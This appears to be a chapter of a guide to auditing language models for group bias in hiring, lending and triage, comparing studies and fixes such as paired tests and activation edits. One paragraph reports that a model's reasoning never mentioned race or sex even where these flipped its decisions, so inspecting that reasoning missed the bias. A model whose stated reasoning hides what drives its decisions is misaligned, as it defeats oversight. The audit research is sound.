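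Changing an applicant's name can change a model's decision even when the model shows no significant gap between groups. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant racial gap in the study by Gao and colleagues, but changing the name reversed its decision in 7.4 per cent of pairs, compared with 5.8 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo. The reversals went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, and some may have been random. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found that in 72 to 88 per cent of the cases where a new name greatly changed a model's wording, the wording was also unstable when the name stayed the same. An employer could therefore run each application twice and send those with differing results to a recruiter, without knowing anyone's group.

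Because a paired test varies only the signal of group membership, it can't show that a model undervalues a type of experience that is more common in one group. The auditor should therefore also compare the groups' selection rates among real applicants for each position.

### Conflicting results in hiring

Recent studies disagree about whom language models favour, partly because they use different signals and ask different questions. Gao and colleagues changed names and asked for a yes-or-no answer. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, stated each candidate's sex, race and disability. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, used graduation dates to signal age and had models choose between two candidates. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, changed names,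 pronouns and descriptive words and asked for salary estimates.

| Study | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models, 24,024 pairs each | The 2023 model favoured White-associated names by 2.1 points. Nine later models favoured Black-associated names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no clear gap |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 models, 40,726 requests on hiring, lending and medical triage | None of 36 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests |
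| Wang and colleagues | 29 models, 177 occupations | Models tuned to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than white candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others |
| Bone and colleagues | 10 models, 76 occupations | Older applicants were 1.2 to 12.7 points less likely to be chosen |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 models, 2,484 résumés in 12 versions | Salary estimates were 0.98 to 2.82% higher for men |

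A single model can favour women in one task and men in another. In the study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini recommended women for a callback 1.9 points more often than men. In one comparison by Keita and colleagues, it estimated salaries that were $899 higher on average for men. Wording explains part of the salary gap. In a separate test on 300 résumés, male-coded words such as "decisive" raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while a male name, title and pronouns clearly did so in only four. An employer that uses a model for both shortlisting and setting pay needs to test it on each task.

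Vohra and Ravikiran's result does not prove that current models are fair. In hiring, ratings favoured Black-associated names by 0.05 on a five-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction. The lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as one found in an earlier study of charitable aid.

The results for age and disability deserve more attention because many audits test only race and sex. But the disability penalty was much smaller than in past experiments with human employers, who gave disabled candidates 41 per cent fewer positive responses, according to Wang and colleagues.

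### Lending and medicine

*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four open models on real US mortgage applications, presenting each as coming from a mostly white or a minority neighbourhood. Across 267,936 evaluations, telling the models to avoid bias did not consistently reduce racial disparities. It also widened the gap in how often they refused loans for "Other", a reason that applicants can hardly contest. Auditors should therefore compare reasons for refusal as well as approval rates.

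*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Omar and co-authors gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients, and recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. These versions stated the patient's group explicitly, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran used only names and found no significant gap in triage.

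Medical auditors also need to decide which errors to count. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) separates undertriage, which gives a patient too little priority, from overtriage, which gives too much. A single measure of how often the answer changes would not distinguish a dangerous delay from an unnecessary test.

### Instructions and redaction

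The simplest correction is to tell the model not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests four such instructions. With short, simple prompts, racial and gender gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When the prompt also included a company's name, location and a description of its culture, the racial gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Across the models, gaps reached 12 points and favoured Black and female candidates.

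Having the models reason before answering removed the gap in some tests, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10 per cent of candidates. Reading that reasoning didn't reveal the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning never mentioned race or sex in the 63 cases where changing the signal reversed its decision. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models but used short prompts, so their result doesn't settle whether realistic prompts still cause gaps. An instruction is worth including, but it shouldn't count as a safeguard until the complete prompt passes a paired test.

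Removing names from résumés leaves many other clues to an applicant's identity. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés had no names but listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models identified ethnicity with scores of 0.93 to nearly 1, where 1 is perfect, and favoured details associated with Chinese and white men. Removing the languages cut one model's score from 0.97 to 0.13. This can work, but languages are a qualification for some jobs.

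Employers should also redact either every applicant's name or none. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models rated résumés with names lower than those without, while others rated them higher.

### Fine-tuning and internal edits

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a method for fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model by equalising the rewards it receives for its answers to two versions of a prompt. The researchers built about 2,500 pairs of prompts and labelled whether the person's group should affect the correct answer, as it sometimes should in medicine. The method made answers depend less on group while preserving their quality on benchmarks, but anyone deploying such a model would still have to test it on their own decisions.

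Fine-tuning can also create disparities. Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after their suppliers tuned them to follow instructions and human preferences. The tuning made the advantage for women about five times as large and the disability penalty two and a half times as large. Bone and colleagues found that similar tuning lowered older applicants' chances by 3.6 points. The team should measure every group again after fine-tuning, as with Amsterdam's reweighing.

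Karvonen and Marks edited the model's internal activations, the numbers that it computes while reading a prompt:

1. They ran the model on texts about people from two groups and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They used the difference between the averages to find a direction, u, along which the groups differed.
3. They found b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
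4. For each new application, they replaced the activations v with v − (v · u − b)u.

If one group averages 3 along u and the other averages 1, the edit sets every applicant's value along u to 2 and changes nothing at right angles to u. The researchers did this for race and sex at every layer of four open models. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point, even when the only clue to race was a historically Black college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

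This is the best evidence for any of these corrections in realistic hiring prompts. However, it covers only two racial groups, Black and white candidates, and two genders, men and women, and most of the prompts had no detailed job description. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have.

### Using the model only to extract facts

An organisation can limit the language model to extracting facts, such as qualifications and years of experience, and pass them to a separate scoring model that it can audit and constrain in the usual ways. The study by Nghiem and colleagues partly supports this approach. Four models wrote nearly a million résumé summaries, each with three factual sentences and one evaluating the candidate. Changing the candidate's name had little effect on the factual sentences but sometimes greatly changed the evaluation.

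The researchers then had two of the models, Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, score candidates out of 10, using summaries that Gemma had written. With only the evaluative sentence as input, Gemma's scores for the same résumé differed by at least 2 points between names in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent with the original résumé. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 14 and 5 per cent.

The study didn't test the full arrangement with a separate scoring model. The language model could also make more extraction errors for one group, for example by failing to recognise foreign degrees, so auditors should check a sample of extracted facts against the originals. The arrangement is still a sensible choice for high-stakes decisions when organisations can't edit the language model, because they control the scoring model that produces the final score.

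### Re-testing after a change

A passing audit result applies only to the model and prompt that the auditor tested. In the study by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's models went from favouring White-associated names by 2.1 points to favouring Black-associated names by 0.6 points, and then to no clear gap. An employer that switched models without retesting would have relied on an outdated result and could still face a discrimination claim.

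| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Instructions, company description or answer format | Same-name repeats and the paired test, using the complete new prompt for each job |
| Cut-off or share of candidates to accept | The paired test and selection rates at the new level |
| Types of job, loan or patient | The paired test on applications or cases of the new type |
| Supplier's model or its settings | All of these tests, the pairs with a known right answer and the check of extracted facts. The team must also recalculate any internal edit and redo any fine-tuning |

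The contract should let the deployer stay on a fixed version and require notice before the supplier withdraws it. The deployer can also submit the same small set of applications every week. If the answers change by more than they normally do between repeats, the supplier may have updated the model without notice. Staff should then take over the decisions until the model passes the fairness checks again.
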